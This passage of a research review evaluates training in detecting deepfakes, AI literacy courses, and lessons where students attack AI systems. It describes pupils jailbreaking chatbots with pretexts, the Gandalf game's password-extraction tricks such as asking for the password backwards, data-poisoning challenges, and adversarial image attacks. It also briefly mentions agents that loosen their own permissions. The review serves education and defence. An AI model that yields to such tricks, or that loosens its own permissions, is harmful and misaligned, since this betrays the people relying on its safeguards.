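| Practice with feedback but no tips | 60.0% | 63.6% | 84.3% |
| An explanation of how image generators work | 64.5% | 64.0% | 84.0% |

Only the two sets of tips produced a reliable improvement on the day of the lesson, and two weeks later no group did reliably better than the people who had no lesson. In a replication with 561 people, the game also worked on the day, and the benefit of the illustrated tips lasted the two weeks. The tips probably have a lasting effect, but one much smaller than the 13-point gain measured on the day.

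Part of that gain may not be better judgement. A person who becomes quicker to call any picture fake will catch more fakes but also reject more real photographs. The accuracy measure used for overclaiming (d′) separates the two. Here H is the share of fakes that people called fake and F is the share of real photographs that they called fake:

no lesson: z(0.613) − z(0.160) ≈ 1.28

illustrated tips: z(0.743) − z(0.200) ≈ 1.49

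Accuracy rose, but people would still have caught 67% of the fakes if it had stayed at 1.28 while they became this much more suspicious. On these averages, nearly 6 of the 13 points could come from suspicion alone. The estimate is rough because the drop in recognising real photographs was uncertain, and the data fit anything from a one-point improvement to a nine-point decline. Geissler and colleagues' test of whether the lessons made people more sceptical of real images was inconclusive, though they conclude that the lessons did not.

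The result for the last lesson in the table matters most for technical understanding. Participants read a one-paragraph explanation, in plain language, of how a program learns patterns from millions of pictures and produces new ones on request, but they recognised fakes no better than people who had read nothing. Knowing in general how a system works evidently isn't enough to enable people to recognise what it produces. The explanation didn't mention what errors to look for, however, and a longer one that connected the method to its typical mistakes might have worked.

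Practice with feedback was the least successful lesson, but the people who had it were the most confident afterwards, scoring 74 out of 100 compared with 68 for those who had no lesson. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the practice raised people's confidence without improving their performance.

The effects of longer training seemed to last longer. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 adults to recognise artificial faces, in sessions of about half an hour including tests. About half watched a five-minute video about errors common to five image generators and answered ten practice questions. The rest had a shorter video and five questions about a single generator. Everyone took the test on images from one generator only.

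Training people to spot images from one specific generator worked better than general training. Among people who judged single images from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 82% to 94% after the specific course and from 75% to 76% after the general one. For the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general course lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%, as participants began to mistake real photographs for fakes. But participants in the specific course were tested only on the generator they had learned about, and people outside a study seldom know which program might have made a doubtful profile picture.

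In this case, both skill and confidence increased after the specific courses, with confidence rising from 3.4 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Confidence hardly changed after the general course.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again without further training, and Guo and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy. This result is promising, but the evidence is limited. The retest reused the images from the test after the course, though results on a set of new images looked similar. Each combination of course and generator had only about 34 people, too few to detect a moderate decline. A third of the original participants didn't return, and those who did may have been the most interested. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the original improvement could have come from practice on the first test.

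The artificial faces were also out of date by the time the results appeared. Makers of image generators correct visible errors, and a person who has learned to look for merged fingers may trust a fake picture because its fingers look right. Guo and colleagues accept that their list of errors will need constant updating, and that checking images by eye may not be enough in future.

Another kind of training, *inoculation*, tries to prepare people for deceptive tactics by exposing them to a weakened form of manipulation or explaining a trick before they encounter it. In research that Geissler and colleagues review, inoculation games reduced the credibility of misinformation more than graphics did, and neither games nor graphics reduced belief in accurate information. Geissler and colleagues doubt that knowing the tactics is enough to detect a deepfake, because people must also notice small visual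 errors.

Trainers have begun to use imitation voices as well. *Security Education in Higher Education through AI-Powered Gamification* (2026) describes a set of short games, including one in which an AI chatbot plays a telephone scammer. Nine technical experts tried the games and praised the realism of the call. They also warned that players of another game, about scam text messages, could guess the right answers without understanding them. The experts' opinions can help improve the games, but they can't show that a student would hang up on a real scammer.

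### AI literacy courses

Much more has been written about courses on AI in general. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combined 57 results from 16 articles on classes for schoolchildren. The average effect was 0.89 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.24. If scores follow a normal curve, this would put the average pupil who had taken a class ahead of about 81% of the pupils in the comparison.

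That is a very large effect for a school course, and its meaning depends on how the studies measured AI literacy. A course can raise pupils' test scores or their opinion of their own knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) pooled three comparisons of self-rated and tested AI literacy, covering 2,765 people, and found a correlation of only 0.055. The margin of error ran from −0.05 to 0.16, and one study supplied 77% of the weight. The comparisons measured people at one moment, so they don't show whether the pupils whose confidence rises most during a course also learn the most. Still, the weak correlation makes it unsafe to treat a gain in one measure as a gain in the other.

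The analysis of school classes found no significant differences by year of publication, type of publication or school level, and concluded that such classes work consistently across settings. But it covered only sixteen articles, too few to support that conclusion, because a sample that small can reveal only large differences.

Even when training raises test scores, the gains may be narrow. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) evaluated a training programme for users of AI in robotics, whose first group was five members of the US Navy and eight people from community colleges. Trainees improved significantly on the quizzes that followed each unit but not on either of two general AI literacy tests. With so few people, a modest improvement on the general tests could have gone undetected. Alternatively, trainees may have learned what the units taught but been unable to apply it to other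 questions. If so, students could be expected to understand prompt injection only if their course taught it explicitly.

The way a course presents its material also makes a difference, but not consistently. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static lessons, using questions before and after on four topics, which included fairness and language models but not security. People who used the simulations improved on three topics. The static lessons also worked for some topics, and which format did better depended on the topic.

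*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people act out the training of a language model. They then scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale, particularly on items about data and understanding AI concepts. On the two items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence, the groups scored almost the same (5.53 and 5.42 for recognition). The exercise may have taught people how a language model learns without making them feel better able to tell when AI is influencing them.

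Small studies without a control group can make a course look better than it is. In *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), older adults used a teaching tool called Litti, and their average scores rose by 0.72 points for knowledge of AI and 0.37 for detecting AI-generated content. The participant who started lowest, at 1.64, gained 2.18 points, while one of the highest scorers lost 0.36. The tool may suit beginners best, but people who score unusually low once also tend to do better the next time without any teaching, because an unusually low score is partly bad luck.

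### Lessons in attacking AI

Some teachers let students attack an AI system themselves. *Beyond Black-Boxes* (Broll and Grover, 2023) described activities that introduced high school students to adversarial examples. *Panda or not Panda?* (2023) presented an interactive tool for exploring attacks on image classifiers, including the fast gradient sign method, and interviewed seven experts, six of whom had taught the subject, about its use in teaching. The experts' approval is a reason to try the tool with students, but the interviews do not show what beginners would learn from it.

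*Breakable Machine*, a game for pupils aged 10 to 15, needs no mathematics. Hilke, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Breakable Machine*, explain how it works:

1. The teacher sets a label, such as "astronaut", and pupils point their phone cameras at themselves.
2. They try clothes, props and backgrounds until an image classifier gives them that label with high confidence.
3. A heat map shows which parts of the picture counted most towards the result.
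4. Pupils look through the classifier's training pictures to find out why.

In one example, the classifier identified an empty drinking glass as an astronaut, probably because every astronaut in its training pictures wore a helmet with a round glass visor. A pupil who works this out has understood that a model can be very confident and wrong, and that its mistakes depend on the examples it learned from. The game doesn't cover changes to an image that are too small to see. Hilke and colleagues left evaluating what pupils learn to future work.

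*AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuralFortify, a website for pupils aged about 11 to 14 that runs real models in a browser. Pupils first fool an image classifier by making small changes to its input images, then copy the classifier by querying it. Finally, they defend it and test whether their defence survives a new attack designed to get round it.

The last step corrects the mistake of judging a classifier's resistance by one weak attack. Yocam and colleagues trained a classifier on small pictures in ten categories, and it labelled 79% of the test pictures correctly. When they used the fast gradient sign method to shift each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range in a single step, accuracy fell to 5.8%. Ten smaller steps within the same limit reduced it to 0.2%. A pupil who tried only the first attack would think the classifier had some resistance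 left, although the ten-step attack could defeat it almost every time.

Another module of NeuralFortify teaches pupils that security involves choosing between errors. Pupils set the score at which a filter blocks a message as a scam. In a trial by Yocam and colleagues on 1,673 messages, a filter of this type raised 15 false alarms and missed 18 scams at a low threshold, and raised 2 false alarms but missed 36 scams at a high one. No setting avoids both errors, so pupils have to decide which matters more. Anyone who decides how often an AI agent should stop and ask for approval faces the same choice.

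Yocam and colleagues collected no data from learners and present the NeuralFortify website only as proof that such teaching is possible. They also point out that no public dataset exists for measuring AI security literacy, so a teacher who wanted to evaluate the website would have to write a test first. A similar curriculum, the Secure-AI Project, combines basic AI concepts with privacy and online protection. It completed a pilot at an Illinois high school in spring 2026.

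Kakkad and colleagues wrote two capture-the-flag challenges to teach university students about data poisoning. In one, the student attacks a chatbot that trains on what users tell it. The student has to craft examples that look legitimate but lead the model to misclassify something else later. Unlike in the spam filter example, the labels are correct, so checking them wouldn't reveal the attack. Kakkad and colleagues report that the challenges aroused students' interest in such attacks, but this doesn't show that the students could find poisoned data.

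The only class with before-and-after figures on prompt injection had just 12 students, all girls in a cybersecurity course that Thomas Heverin taught at the Baldwin School in Pennsylvania from late September to early November 2025. In *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom*, Heverin describes how they saw a demonstration, then spent several weeks trying to bypass the safeguards of various language models and recording which attempts worked. Their average confidence that they could successfully test a prompt injection rose from 1.08 to 4.75.

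An average of 1.08 among 12 people means that nearly all chose the lowest answer, which isn't surprising for a skill that most had never tried. Weeks of practice at that skill made a large rise almost certain. There was no comparison class, and the teacher was also the researcher. The girls' work is better evidence than their ratings. Their early requests were blunt, but later ones used pretexts, and some of those succeeded. They also found that some models resisted far better than others, which corrects the idea that all chatbots are alike.

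The students mostly practised jailbreaking, although the course called it prompt injection. They learned that wording can defeat a safeguard, which is part of understanding injection, but this doesn't show whether they would suspect a hidden line in a CV. Heverin reports that discovering the safeguards' fragility made the students more sceptical of AI at first and eventually more confident in their ability to judge it.

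### A million players and one password

The largest exercise in attacking chatbots is Gandalf, a public game in which players write messages to persuade a language model to reveal a password. They need the password to reach the next level, which has different defences. According to *Gandalf the Red* (2025), more than a million people had played since May 2023 and submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

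They had spent a combined 25 years on it. Spread over a million players, that is

25 × 365 × 24 × 60 / 1,000,000 ≈ 13 minutes each

The 13-minute average probably combines a large group who tried a few messages and left with a small group who played for hours. It is still far longer than most hospital employees spent on a page about phishing, and the players chose to play. A game can hold people's attention, which the phishing trials could not do.

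What players learn is unknown. The game's designers wanted varied, realistic attacks for testing defences, and the password lets them check automatically whether an attack has worked, but not whether the player knows why. Someone can pass a level by luck or with a trick from a friend. A player who gets through by asking for the password backwards may conclude that the model has a silly gap in its rules, and miss the more useful lesson that rules and requests reach the model as one stream of text, so closing one gap leaves others.

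Gandalf also keeps the player in the attacker's position. A version that taught defence might give players an assistant, a mailbox and an ordinary task, with a prompt injection in only some rounds. Rounds without an attack would be essential because players could otherwise win by rejecting everything, just as people in the deepfake trials could catch more fakes by distrusting every photograph.

### The levels that teaching has reached

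The table compares the main forms of teaching by the three levels of knowing: awareness, explaining and spotting. Carrying out an attack doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels, because a person can copy a trick without being able to explain it or notice when someone else uses it.

| Teaching | Best evidence of learning | Highest level shown | About attacks on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake phishing emails (Ho and colleagues) | Slightly fewer clicks than in an untrained group | Spotting | No |
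| Illustrated deepfake tips (Geissler and colleagues) | More fakes recognised than in an untrained group | Spotting | No |
| Deepfake videos with practice (Guo and colleagues) | Higher accuracy than before, with no untrained group | Spotting | No |
| Interactive simulations (*Thinking Like a Scientist*) | More right answers than before on three topics | Explaining, in part | No |
| Prompt injection class (Heverin) | Successful attacks and higher confidence | Awareness, and carrying out attacks | Yes |
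| Data-poisoning challenges (Kakkad and colleagues) | Greater interest | Awareness | Yes |
| Gandalf (*Gandalf the Red*) | Passwords obtained | Carrying out attacks | Yes |

The low entries for the last three don't mean that the teaching failed. A student who has spent weeks attacking language models may well be able to explain prompt injection better than most IT professionals, but nobody has tested such students on this alongside a similar group who spent the time on something else.

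None of these lessons and games covers self-modifying code, as their designers describe them. The closest is Kakkad and colleagues' chatbot, which changes as it learns from its users. It could help a student see how an attacker can alter a system's later behaviour without touching its code. It wouldn't teach the difference between malware that rewrites its own script, an agent that loosens its own permissions, and AI that helps to build its successor. A teacher could take a few minutes to test whether people understand these differences by giving them a short news report of each kind and asking what had changed, and who or what had changed it.
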